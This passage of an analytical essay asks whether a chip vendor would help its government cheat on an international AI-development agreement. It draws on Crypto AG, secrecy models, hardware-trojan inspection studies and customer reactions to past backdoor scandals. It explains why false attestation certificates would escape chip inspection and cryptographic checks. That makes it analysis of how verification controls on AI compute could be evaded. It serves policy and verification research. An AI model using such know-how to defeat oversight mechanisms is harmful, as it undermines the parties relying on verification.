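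Iran is the hardest customer to explain, because its government had been hostile to the United States since 1979 and had heard the rumours repeatedly. Several things probably contributed. Reagan's evidence could have come from an informer or a bug, so his remark did not point to one supplier. Iran may not have had the experts to design its own cipher machines. The same agencies also influenced most of the foreign firms it could have turned to, so Iran could have rightly suspected Crypto AG and still not known which supplier to use instead.

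Iran arrested Bühler in March 1992 and held him for about nine months. It accused him of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol, but never mentioned rigged machines, so the arrest was apparently not a case of a customer discovering the rigging. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably seized him to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. The BND secretly paid his $1 million bail after the White House refused to contribute.

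Bühler, who had not known the secret, came home in January 1993. The company dismissed him two months later, against its owners' wishes, and he told the press that its machines contained backdoors for German and American intelligence. The Swiss police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of the others could describe any tampering, and the search for the owners got no further than a Liechtenstein foundation that held German money. Swiss foreign intelligence already knew that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, but told the police it had no evidence of this. In 1997 the police gave the company, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive results, which it could use to reassure customers.

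The affair made the BND fear exposure. It was also worried about rising costs and its relations with European partners, and in December 1993 it agreed to sell its half. The CIA became the sole owner the following June, at a total price of $17.1 million. The argument from reputation depends on the home government also fearing a scandal. Here that fear helped persuade one government to leave, but the other took over its share.

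In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published the minutes of a 1975 meeting between Crypto AG and the American electronics company Motorola. The minutes listed an NSA cryptographer, Nora Mackebee, as present. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a mailing-list message summarising the newspaper's next article, quotes Crypto AG dismissing the charges as "pure invention" and as a repeat of tales from 25 or more years before. A few years later the company's chief executive argued that nobody could be secretly controlling it, because a Liechtenstein holding company owned it.

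This kind of answer left even specialists unsure. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in 2008, "We don't know the truth here". After the agencies' own histories came out, he wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020) that people had "long known" about the backdoors. Both remarks fairly describe how a well-informed outsider felt at the time, and a government deciding whether to replace its cipher machines would have been in much the same position.

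### What exposure cost, and who paid

It is hard to tell how much business Crypto AG lost because of the reports of the 1990s, since it had other problems too. The company had stopped making a profit in 1987, five years before Bühler's arrest. There was a recession, more governments were building their own equipment, and good encryption was becoming available as ordinary software. By 1995 Crypto AG was struggling to survive, and the CIA was channelling money into it through Swiss banks.

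A normal company could not have counted on such an owner, so Crypto AG's survival until 2018 does not show that its customers stayed loyal until then. The evidence that customers kept buying despite their suspicions is much stronger for the fifteen years before the arrest, when the company made most of its money from them and supplied 80–90% of the world market for cipher equipment, by Crypto Museum's estimate.

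In 2018 the company split up. Three of its directors took over the Swiss business, and a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, bought much of the rest for a new firm called Crypto International. Linde may not have known about the CIA's role in the company. Shortly before the story became public, the Swiss economics ministry suspended the successor companies' general export licences, and in June 2020 the government put off their individual applications indefinitely. In July a Swiss newspaper reported that Crypto International was about to lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

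Export officials caused much of this collapse, although it resembles the one that the argument from reputation predicts, and GPDel found that the suspension had no proper legal basis. The collapse also hurt the wrong people, because the CIA had run the company for decades, taken what it wanted and left before the proof appeared. In the formula, L is what the guilty party still has to lose on the day of discovery, which was almost nothing fifty years after the purchase.

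### The independent companies that helped

The agencies did not own Siemens or Motorola, which makes those companies better comparisons for a modern chip vendor than Crypto AG itself.

The BND asked Siemens to pay for half of Crypto AG in 1969, but Siemens backed out. Siemens still ran an advisory board through which German codebreakers influenced the designs, and it agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked who was behind the company. Several of Crypto AG's managers came from Siemens, including Heinz Wagner, chief executive from 1976 to 1988. Siemens also developed the HC-520, a portable machine that sold well in South America. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) also lists support from large German technology companies among the operation's features.

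Motorola joined the project in 1974 because Crypto AG's engineers had little experience with microprocessors. The CIA approached Motorola's chief executive, Bob Galvin, through a front company. He did not learn who owned Crypto AG, but he knew that the CIA and the NSA were providing the designs. Motorola programmed the NSA's algorithm into one of its processors. In return, it could use any technology that came out of the project, and the US government promised to cover its losses. These terms look modest for a company of Motorola's size, but its risk was also small because the finished machines carried another company's name.

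Philips, a large, independent Dutch company with customers all over the world, went further and deceived a NATO member with one of its own products. In the 1980s Türkiye wanted to use the Aroflex, a secure NATO machine that Philips made, for its own diplomatic messages. Philips worked with Dutch intelligence and the NSA to produce a special version that looked genuine but that the NSA could break.

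Leaked CIA and BND documents mention many other firms. Crypto Museum sorts them into three that the agencies owned, fourteen that they controlled to some degree, and two that they did not control. The categories are loose and the list is incomplete, but this is still a poor record for an industry whose products were worth buying only if customers could trust them.

Gretag, one of the two exceptions, shows that a company could refuse. Its quick-tempered founder would not cooperate. After his death, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy took over the profitable business and for years declined to sell it. The NSA could read about 7% of the traffic from Gretag's newer machines, compared with 96% from Crypto AG's electronic ones.

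Gretag's machines were therefore far better, but customers could not tell. The agencies cut Crypto AG's prices to keep buyers away from Gretag and spread stories that Gretag's equipment was bad. In 1991 the American telecoms company AT&T bought Gretag, after pressure from the CIA. False accusations weaken the deterrent, and here the government with the most to gain was making them deliberately.

### How far the comparison reaches

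After 1970 Crypto AG's owners wanted intelligence more than profit, so the threat of lost sales could not deter them from cheating as it would ordinary shareholders. Those years are therefore weak evidence of what an independent chip vendor would choose. Hagelin's decisions before 1970 and those of Philips and Motorola are more relevant.

The CIA, however, could buy Hagelin's help for a small sum. In 1959 accountants valued his company at less than $2 million, so the $600,000 the CIA paid him the next year was at least 30% of its value. The same share of a $500 billion company would be $150 billion, which no intelligence agency could hide in its budget. Hagelin also owned the firm, made the decision and kept the money himself. A government that wanted help from a large listed company would need something other than a proportionate bribe, such as legal compulsion or pressure on a few individuals.

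The market for cipher machines was also unusually secretive. Most buyers were governments, which used specialised equipment, sometimes with an algorithm unique to each of them, and had little reason to publish what they found. A leading AI chip has many buyers, and independent researchers publish its flaws. The NSA recognised by the late 1980s that academic cryptographers were making it harder to hide a weakness in an algorithm. Such outside scrutiny should make it riskier to put a backdoor in every chip than it was for Crypto AG to rig its machines. It offers much less protection against a false certificate for a few machines in a government's own data centre, because no outside researcher would ever handle them.

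Crypto AG's customers had a strong reason to leave, because their own diplomatic and military messages were at stake, yet many stayed through years of well-founded suspicion. If a chip vendor helped its government cheat on a treaty, customers who were not the victims would have less reason to leave, so reputation would be a weaker safeguard.

Switzerland fared best, and it did not rely on Crypto AG's reputation. Hagelin had insisted that the Swiss get secure machines, but Swiss specialists also tested what they bought and sometimes influenced the design. GPDel found no case in which Crypto AG had sold them a weak machine. Another Swiss supplier did sell insecure equipment to the federal administration, so buying from a domestic company was not enough without testing. GPDel concluded that a government can do almost nothing to make a foreign supplier trustworthy and should buy its encryption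 from domestic firms that it can inspect. A government in an AI agreement with a rival cannot follow that advice, because it needs to trust reports from the chips its rival uses.

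## Whether complicity would be discovered

A vendor that helps its government cheat keeps its reputation and its customers unless somebody notices something odd in a chip or a report, shows that it was deliberate, and shows that the vendor knew. Several of Crypto AG's customers noticed a weakness but accepted it as a mistake.

The yearly chance of discovery in the earlier formula, q, is the chance that outsiders complete all three steps. Suppose they have a 20% chance each year of noticing an anomaly, then a 20% chance of proving that it was deliberate and, if they do, a 50% chance of tracing it to the vendor. Then q is 2%, and the vendor in the earlier example refuses to help. If the chance of proving intent is 2% instead, q falls to 0.2% and the vendor agrees. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that easier detection is not enough to deter a vendor if nobody can prove intent.

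### Inspecting the chips

The most direct way to look for a backdoor is to take a chip apart and compare it with its design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips from different manufacturing generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. A red team made ten small changes to each chip's design files, and a blue team tried to find them without knowing where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team changed the files because a finished chip can't be rewired. Changing the files produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and design as altering the chip would.

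The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared the pictures with the design, one standard cell at a time. (A standard cell is a small block that carries out a logical operation.)

| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
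| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. That is a good result, since a few people could check 517 cells by hand.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues analysed the same pictures with a better method and found all 40 changes, though with more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. They also found that some cells that do different things look the same from the back, a problem that sharper pictures may not solve. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, and the software usually could not tell the two cells in a pair apart. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, and leading AI chips have much smaller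 features than any of these four. Avoiding the lookalike cells added only 0.013% to the chip's area in their test, but it depends on the designer wanting the chip to be easy to inspect.

Size is another difficulty. The blue team examined slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. A leading AI processor has hundreds of times that area, so one microscope working at the same speed would probably need more than a year to examine it. A government could buy more microscopes, but it would still destroy every chip it examined. Dorschel and colleagues say X-ray methods that leave the chip intact still need a particle accelerator as their light source, and infrared imaging shows too little detail.

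A rival government would also need the vendor's design files, which are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. Even those would not be enough, because both studies assume that the design can be trusted and that any tampering happens later, at the factory or in transit. Under a treaty, however, the designer is the suspect. If the vendor put a backdoor into the design, the chip would match the design and the inspection would find nothing.

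The comparison would still help a government whose engineers could study the design, since it would stop the vendor from showing them an innocent design and shipping a different chip. But those engineers would have to recognise a deliberate weakness in a design with billions of transistors, and neither study tested whether anyone can do that.

A mismatch would not do much to incriminate the vendor either. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the files, at the factory or in transit, could make this kind of change. So the method is best at finding the tampering that a vendor can most easily blame on someone else.

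Other tests measure a working chip from outside, for example by recording its electromagnetic emissions. According to *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), most of these tests need a chip known to be good, or labelled examples, for comparison. A rival government that suspects every chip has none it knows to be good. The paper proposes a test that looks for unusual patterns without a reference, which would suit that government better, although finding one would be only the first of the three steps.

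### When there is no altered chip

Inspecting chips cannot expose a false certificate, because the certified key need not belong to a physical chip. Inspectors could dissect a hundred processors from the data centre and find that every one was what the vendor sold.

Mathematical checks would not expose a vendor's complicity either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) states that, under standard assumptions, an attacker could forge certificates of this kind "only with negligibly small probability". But a vendor has the real signing key, so it does not need to forge them.

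Any evidence would have to come from elsewhere. For example, the vendor might have certified more chips than its factories made, or the data centre might use more electricity than its declared work requires. Gloria Z suggests that monitoring power and network traffic could help to reveal such discrepancies. Those measurements could show that the home government was cheating, but not how, and a vendor could say that it had been deceived too.

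Trask and colleagues make the more reassuring argument that the vendor's secret firmware is the same for every user, so a cloud operator cannot turn it against one victim. The chip also ties the firmware's version to the key that signs the chip's reports, so a machine cannot misreport which version it is running.

This is a good argument about weaknesses that a complicit vendor puts in every chip. If a vendor weakened the shared firmware, any researcher who bought the product could find the weakness. But finding it can take a long time. Intel (2026) describes a flaw called SinkClose, which affected AMD processors dating back to 2006, in a security report comparing its own products with AMD's. Researchers presented the flaw publicly in 2024.

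The argument does not cover certificates. Each chip has its own, so a vendor can issue a false one without changing the firmware that everyone shares. Trask and colleagues accept that the root of trust is broken if the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys. Their argument is also about cloud operators, who cannot give one customer different firmware. But the vendor writes and signs the firmware, so a rival government would still have to rely on the vendor to send everyone the same version.

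A vendor's silence about a flaw it knows of falls between these cases. The flaw is in every chip, so other people may find it, but finding it does not show that the vendor already knew about it.

### How long people keep a secret

People are a more promising source of evidence than chips. An engineer who comes forward with an internal message could complete all three steps at once, because the message might describe the weakness, show that it was deliberate and name the people who approved it.

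Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. In this model, everyone who knows has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

and the chance that it comes out within t years is

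1 − e<sup>−φt</sup>

Grimes estimated p from three scandals by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. The lowest estimate comes from PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. It is about one in 250,000, based on 30,000 people over six years. The highest, about one in 4,000, comes from the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, based on 500 people over six years. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same estimate as PRISM.

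The table applies the lowest and highest rates to groups of 20 and 2,000. The last column uses the earlier example of a vendor with $500 billion to lose and a 10% discount rate, and assumes that complicity could be discovered only through a leak.

| People who know | Leak rate | Chance per year | Chance within ten years | Expected loss in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Lowest | 0.008% | 0.08% | about $0.4 billion |
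| 20 | Highest | 0.49% | 4.8% | about $23 billion |
| 2,000 | Lowest | 0.81% | 7.8% | about $38 billion |
| 2,000 | Highest | 39% | 98% | about $397 billion |

In that example, the vendor refused only if the yearly chance of discovery was above about 0.42%. If 2,000 people know the secret, the chance is above that threshold at either rate. If only 20 people know, it is barely above the threshold at the highest rate and about one-fiftieth of it at the lowest.

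The only people who would seem to need to know about false certificates are those who control the signing keys, the officials who made the request, and perhaps a few executives and lawyers. A backdoor in every chip would probably involve more people, because engineers design and test each part of a chip and some of them might notice it. But most of Crypto AG's staff never knew its machines were rigged, so the number of people who work on a product is only an upper limit on how many of them know its secret.

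Grimes modeled the exposure of conspiracies to try to show that very large ones are implausible. A faked Moon landing would have involved about 411,000 people and, under the model, would have had a 95% chance of exposure in less than four years. Small groups are much less likely to be exposed. At the lowest leak rate, 125 people could keep a secret for a century with only a 5% chance of exposure.

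There are several reasons to distrust the exact numbers:

- The three cases are all conspiracies that failed. Grimes accepts that this could make the leak rate too high, since nobody can count the secrets that never came out.
- The head counts probably make it too low. The PRISM figure includes the whole staff of the NSA. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher, and a group of 20 would have a 0.8% chance of exposure each year.
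- The model assumes that any leak is enough. Two of the three cases suggest otherwise. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors at the FBI before the forensic scandal became public, and people had questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee study years before a whistleblower exposed it in 1972. Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss police the truth in 1977, and it made little difference.
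- People differ. Grimes expects the leak rate to vary with how committed the participants are. Intelligence services choose people who can keep secrets, and a gag order might threaten anyone who talks with prison.

The formula also mistakenly treats φ, a probability that cannot exceed one, as a rate, so even a conspiracy of a million people has at most a 63% chance of exposure in its first year. The error hardly affects results for small groups. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) because the original formula was wrong when the number of participants changed over time. It allowed the total chance of exposure to fall as participants died, which is impossible. The correction leaves the results for a constant number of people unchanged, including those in the table.

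The model is therefore a better guide to the importance of group size than to the actual odds. Counting only the people who know about the vendor's help may also be too narrow, because many more might know that the home government was breaking the agreement, such as the researchers training the forbidden AI model. If one of them talked, the rival government would ask how the machines had kept producing clean reports and would look closely at the vendor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and lists chip production among the subjects they could cover. Such programmes would help most with false certificates, because there is little physical evidence of them.

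### Are secrets getting harder to keep?

*The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015), by Peter Swire, then a fellow at the New America Foundation, argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out well before that, according to New America's summary. Alston Privacy lists Swire's reasons: the power and reach of computing and the internet, the libertarian outlook of many information technology workers, and changes in how agencies collect signals intelligence. The first two apply to chip companies at least as well as to spy agencies, because chip companies keep their records on computer networks and many of their engineers could find another job if they left in protest.

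Swire used "half-life" loosely, but taking it literally illustrates how much a shorter one could matter. If half of all secrets come out within 25 years, at a constant rate, the chance that a secret comes out in a given year is about 2.7%. If the half-life drops to ten years, that chance rises to 6.7%. For the vendor with $500 billion to lose, the expected loss rises from about $107 billion to about $201 billion.

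Those chances are much higher than the ones Grimes's model gives for 20 people, and the two estimates are hard to reconcile unless Swire had in mind secrets involving many more people. A large surveillance programme needs thousands of staff and leaves documents on many computers, while a false certificate might leave one line in a log. Swire's trend probably makes both more likely to be discovered, but a rival government should not assume that a false certificate would come to light as quickly as a surveillance programme.

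Deterrence also depends on what the vendor and its government believe about the risk. In an extract from his paper, published on Just Security, Swire says that intelligence agencies' isolation makes it harder for them to predict how outsiders will react to a secret programme. An agency that underestimates the reaction will tell a vendor that the risk is small, and the vendor may agree to help even if the real risk should have deterred it.

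### Telling a backdoor from a mistake

Chips have so many ordinary security flaws that one more is rarely suspicious. Intel counted the vulnerabilities that it and AMD disclosed from 2023 to 2025 in the firmware that runs their confidential-computing features and the firmware that acts as the root of trust.

| Firmware | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 55 | 31 |
| Root of trust | 85 | 12 |

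Intel published these numbers to make AMD look bad, and a company that searches harder or discloses more will have a higher count. For deniability, though, the total matters more than the ranking. The two companies disclosed 183 flaws in three years, more than one a week, in the parts of their products that an AI agreement would rely on most. Intel says it dealt with 374 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2024 alone.

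Careful outside reviews find more flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), which Google's confidential-computing team helped produce, examined the technology Intel uses to protect whole virtual machines. The review found several vulnerabilities, along with other weaknesses and bugs, most of them in the version customers were using at the time. Intel has since fixed all the vulnerabilities. The process worked as it should between a vendor and a large customer, and nobody needed to ask whether Intel had put the flaws there on purpose.

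Even a flaw in a very sensitive place usually has an innocent explanation. In March 2025 Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a weakness in the way five generations of AMD processors checked that microcode updates were genuine. AMD had relied on a cryptographic function that was too weak for the job. In its report, Intel calls this a fundamental failure of architecture but does not suggest that AMD did it deliberately, although Intel would gain a great deal if customers thought so. A weakness introduced at a government's request might have looked much the same.

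It is hard to prove intent from a flaw alone. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one serious flaw in a thousand is deliberate, and that experts find a feature in a new flaw that is ten times as common in deliberate flaws as in accidental ones. The chance that the new flaw is deliberate rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If somebody instead leaks a document that is ten thousand times as likely to exist if the flaw is deliberate as if it is accidental, the chance rises from 0.1% to about 91%. Technical evidence will often be weak, like the feature, and discovery probably depends on obtaining evidence as strong as the document.

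It is even harder to prove that a vendor kept quiet about a flaw it knew of. An outside researcher who reported the flaw knows when the vendor learned of it and can tell others that the vendor did nothing. But by Intel's count, the companies themselves found 146 of the 183 flaws, about 80%. When a company finds a flaw itself, there may be no outside witness, and a long delay looks like the result of a busy schedule.

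A false certificate, by contrast, is very hard to explain once somebody has proof of it, because a small programming error would not certify a non-existent chip. The vendor could still blame a thief or a dishonest employee. With present hardware, it could also say that its home government had physically extracted a key from a genuine chip without its help. Better protection against physical extraction would remove the last excuse, making the vendor's complicity easier to prove as well as making the chips safer.

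The rival government can leave the agreement or demand other checks on strong suspicion, without this level of proof. Customers in other countries are likely to want more, and they know that the rival government has political reasons to make accusations. That government might also keep its best evidence secret to avoid exposing a spy or an intercepted message. The vendor could therefore lose very little business even if the deception fails to fool the rival government.

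### What AI tools change

AI systems can now do much of the work of a skilled security researcher, and they can examine far more code than people have time to read. This should make it riskier for a vendor to put a backdoor in every chip. Intel publishes the source code of the module at the centre of its virtual-machine protection, so anyone can search it with such tools. Firmware that vendors keep secret is harder to study, but researchers can still test how it behaves. Ruhr University Bochum reports that the chip-inspection team expected machine learning to find the three changes that the team had missed.

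Better tools could make intent harder or easier to prove. They will find many more accidental flaws, which gives a vendor more innocent examples to point to. But as vendors fix those flaws, their products should have fewer left, and a strange weakness that survived years of automated searching would be harder to dismiss as an oversight.

AI tools have little to search when the cheating consists of issuing false certificates. They might find inconsistencies among millions of reports and certificates if the rival government kept them all. But AI might also make the secret easier to keep, because fewer people need to know if AI systems do work that once required engineers. In Grimes's model, halving a small group roughly halves the chance of a leak.

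Vendors and their governments can also use these tools to check whether outside researchers would find a planned backdoor. If they usually would, a government that still wants to cheat has good reason to ask for a few false certificates instead, because these give outside researchers almost nothing to examine and the main risk is that somebody talks.

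## Whether customers would leave

Proof that a vendor helped its government cheat would hurt the vendor only if its customers minded and could buy elsewhere. Companies whose customers suspected them of helping a government have usually kept most of their business. The customers who left were mainly governments, and they often left without proof.

### Who was cheated

Economists usually measure a reputational penalty through share prices. They take the fall in a company's market value when news of its misconduct comes out, subtract the fines and damages investors expect, and attribute most of the rest to business the company will lose because people trust it less.

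*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) measured the losses of companies that had falsified their accounts. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value. About a quarter of that loss came from investors correcting their view of the company's finances, and about 9% came from expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds came from lost reputation, which was more than seven times the loss from legal penalties.

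The result for pollution is very different. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws also lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them, so little of the loss came from damage to their reputations. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an investment company. The reputational loss was probably small because a polluter's customers keep getting the same product as before.

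These two studies don't quite show that cheating customers costs more than harming outsiders, because the victims of false accounts are mainly investors. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a closer comparison, using British financial firms that regulators had punished. Firms that had harmed their customers or investors suffered reputational losses averaging nearly nine times the fine, while firms that had harmed third parties suffered no such loss.

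Individual cases can differ from the pattern. General Motors' shares fell only 1.8% in the week after news of its faulty ignition switches, which killed more than 100 people. Volkswagen lost about a third of its value within days in 2015, after American regulators revealed that it had rigged its diesel engines to pass emissions tests. Volkswagen had misled its buyers too, and investors expected very large fines.

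There is also some evidence that customers do care about harm to outsiders. Strategic Management Society's *Yes corporate social misbehavior harms your brand globally* describes a study of 335 subsidiaries in 109 markets over nine years. News of pollution, corruption or sweatshops in a company's supply chain reduced its foreign sales, wherever the incident had happened. But the article's explanation is that consumers react emotionally to bad news and look for more of it. A cloud company choosing between processors is likely to give more weight to price and performance.

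A chip vendor would probably lose more business by putting a backdoor in every chip than by issuing false certificates for a few government machines, because the false certificates would leave everyone else's chips working as promised. Some customers would still worry, since a vendor that issues one false certificate could issue another. That risk should matter more to a hospital that keeps patient records in a rented enclave than to a company that trains models in its own building and never requests attestation reports from its chips.

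The vendor in the earlier example refused if the yearly chance of discovery was above about 0.42%. Suppose the customers who would leave over a lie told to somebody else account for only a tenth of its $500 billion in business. The vendor then has $50 billion to lose, and it refuses only if the yearly chance of discovery is above about 6.7%.

Nvidia's customers are few and large, which could make them better at punishing it. Three direct customers provided 44% of its revenue in the six months to July 2026, according to its quarterly report. *Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct* argues that big buyers restrain a supplier by monitoring it and by being too valuable to lose. However, the study takes its cases from a database of violations and penalties, and a government is unlikely to penalise a company for help the government itself requested.

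Nvidia also earned 70% of its revenue in the same six months from customers headquartered in the United States. Some of them might not object if Nvidia helped the US government deceive a rival. Others would need to reassure their own foreign clients, so they might pressure Nvidia even if they did not mind the deception themselves.

### Forecasts and sales after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known test of how customers react began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's documents showed that the NSA was collecting data from large American internet companies. Two months later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, forecast that US cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion in sales over three years if competitors took about 10% of the foreign market from them, and $35 billion if competitors took 20%. The forecast drew on a survey in which 10% of the respondents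 outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought losses across the industry could reach $180 billion.

Sales at Amazon's cloud business, the largest, roughly quadrupled from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. This does not refute the forecasts, which compared sales with what they would have been without Snowden's leaks, because Amazon might otherwise have grown even faster. Market shares in Europe are better evidence, because European providers should have gained market share if customers had turned against American ones. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, found that European providers' share of their own market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

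European customers had reason to think the surveillance might affect their own data, so they were closer to being victims than customers would be if their vendor lied to a rival state. They seem to have stayed mainly because no European provider offered the same services at the same scale. The American companies also encrypted more of their traffic and opened data centres in Europe, which gave customers reason to feel that the companies had dealt with the problem.

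Governments were quicker to leave. The German government ended a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon in 2014 because of the disclosures. According to CSIS, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have similarly declined or reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry about American control through its software. Rising costs were another reason, so it is hard to tell how much distrust mattered.

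Cisco, which makes network equipment, lost business in China, the country with the most reason to suspect it. In November 2013 it told investors that orders there had fallen 18% from a year earlier. Orders fell even further in Brazil and Russia. One of its executives said the disclosures were making customers stop and rethink their decisions. China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014.

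There was no public evidence that Cisco had helped the NSA. A document published in May 2014 showed NSA staff opening Cisco packages in transit and tampering with the equipment, and Cisco complained to President Obama. China also had commercial reasons to drop Cisco, since Huawei made similar equipment and the United States had been keeping Huawei out of American networks. Chinese buyers could leave Cisco with little difficulty, more easily than most European cloud customers could leave Amazon.

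### RSA, Juniper and Supermicro

RSA, an American security company, is the closest example of a vendor that customers believed had knowingly helped its government. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had weakened a standard method of generating random numbers. Encryption keys depend on random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. One of RSA's software toolkits used this method by default, and RSA told its customers to stop using the method. In December, journalists reported that the NSA had paid RSA. RSA denied knowingly putting a weakness in its products.

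Several speakers withdrew from RSA's conference in February 2014, but attendance still set a record. RSA's annual revenue stayed at about $1 billion. Most of its customers bought other products, such as the tokens that employees use to log in, which the weak generator did not affect. In 2020 the computer company Dell sold RSA for about $2.1 billion, roughly what its previous owner had paid in 2006.

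Juniper, another maker of network equipment, had a more alarming problem with the same generator. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Somebody had changed a number in the generator, which let them decrypt customers' traffic, and had also added a hidden password. Juniper's sales of security products fell by roughly a quarter in 2016. But they had already been falling as customers moved to newer rivals, and the company's total revenue rose. Juniper presented itself as the victim of an intruder, which probably helped it keep customers.

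Investors reacted much more strongly in October 2018, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on the circuit boards of Supermicro, an American server maker. According to *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet (Kahan, 2026), the allegation was that the chips let foreign agents into the servers without their owners' knowledge. Supermicro's shares fell 41% in a day. Apple and Amazon, which Bloomberg had named as targets, denied the report, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. By the end of 2019 the shares were above their pre-report price.

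The table compares revenue at about the time of each disclosure with revenue two years later, using the companies' accounts.

| Company | Disclosure | Revenue at the time | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (cloud business only) | 2013 | $3.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Cisco | 2013 | $48.6 billion | $49.2 billion |
| RSA | 2013 | about $1 billion | about $1 billion |
| Juniper | 2015 | $4.9 billion | $5.0 billion |
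| Supermicro | 2018 | $3.4 billion | $3.3 billion |

None of these companies collapsed, although growing demand for computing may hide some losses. Share prices can be a misleading measure of customers' reactions. Supermicro's fell because investors expected customers to leave, but they didn't.

This evidence is limited because nobody had proved deliberate help in any of the three product cases. Supermicro's customers mostly had good reason to disbelieve the report, and Juniper's could blame an intruder. Proof such as a signed order or an internal message might have led to a different result. But the vendor would still have explanations, and Crypto AG's customers accepted poor ones for years even though they relied on the machines to protect their own secrets.

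### The H20 dispute

Nvidia's dispute with China shows what can happen when a rival government makes the accusation itself. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules, but in April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for it anyway. Chinese customers had bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia's data-centre chips of that generation in the quarter ending that month. According to Nvidia's report for early 2026, it took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it no longer needed.

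The Trump administration then allowed sales again. A few weeks later, on 31 July, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the claims about tracking and remote shutdown. According to Fortune, the regulator also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking on exported chips.

The regulator published no technical evidence. A reader comment beneath *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Paul Triolo, a China technology expert at a consultancy, who was sceptical about a deliberate backdoor because the announcement had so little detail. Nvidia denied the accusation at once. In its August statement against backdoors, it distinguished a kill switch built into hardware from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's tracking feature.

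Sales did not recover. By November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from the H20 under its new licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises the company's accounts. That was about 1% of the earlier quarter's figure. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

The accusation probably explains only part of this. American licences limited what Nvidia could ship, and Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reported that Beijing was considering an approval process that would require buyers to explain why local chips were not good enough. If Beijing mainly feared a backdoor, it would have little reason to make exceptions for companies that needed better performance.

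In February 2026 the United States began licensing small shipments of a more powerful chip, the H200. The chips had to pass through the United States for inspection, which made them subject to a 25% tariff. In its report for the quarter to April, Nvidia said it had earned nothing from these licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. The first shipments arrived the following quarter. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reported that they made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue.

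ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by late August, according to unnamed sources in the Chinese news report *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (ifeng, 2026). American officials had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company. The two companies took these chips a year after a Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of hiding tracking and shutdown features in its products.

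Even these limited sales then stopped. On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then interim chief executive, said the company would no longer ship the licensed chips to China (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026).

### What Nvidia told a lawmaker

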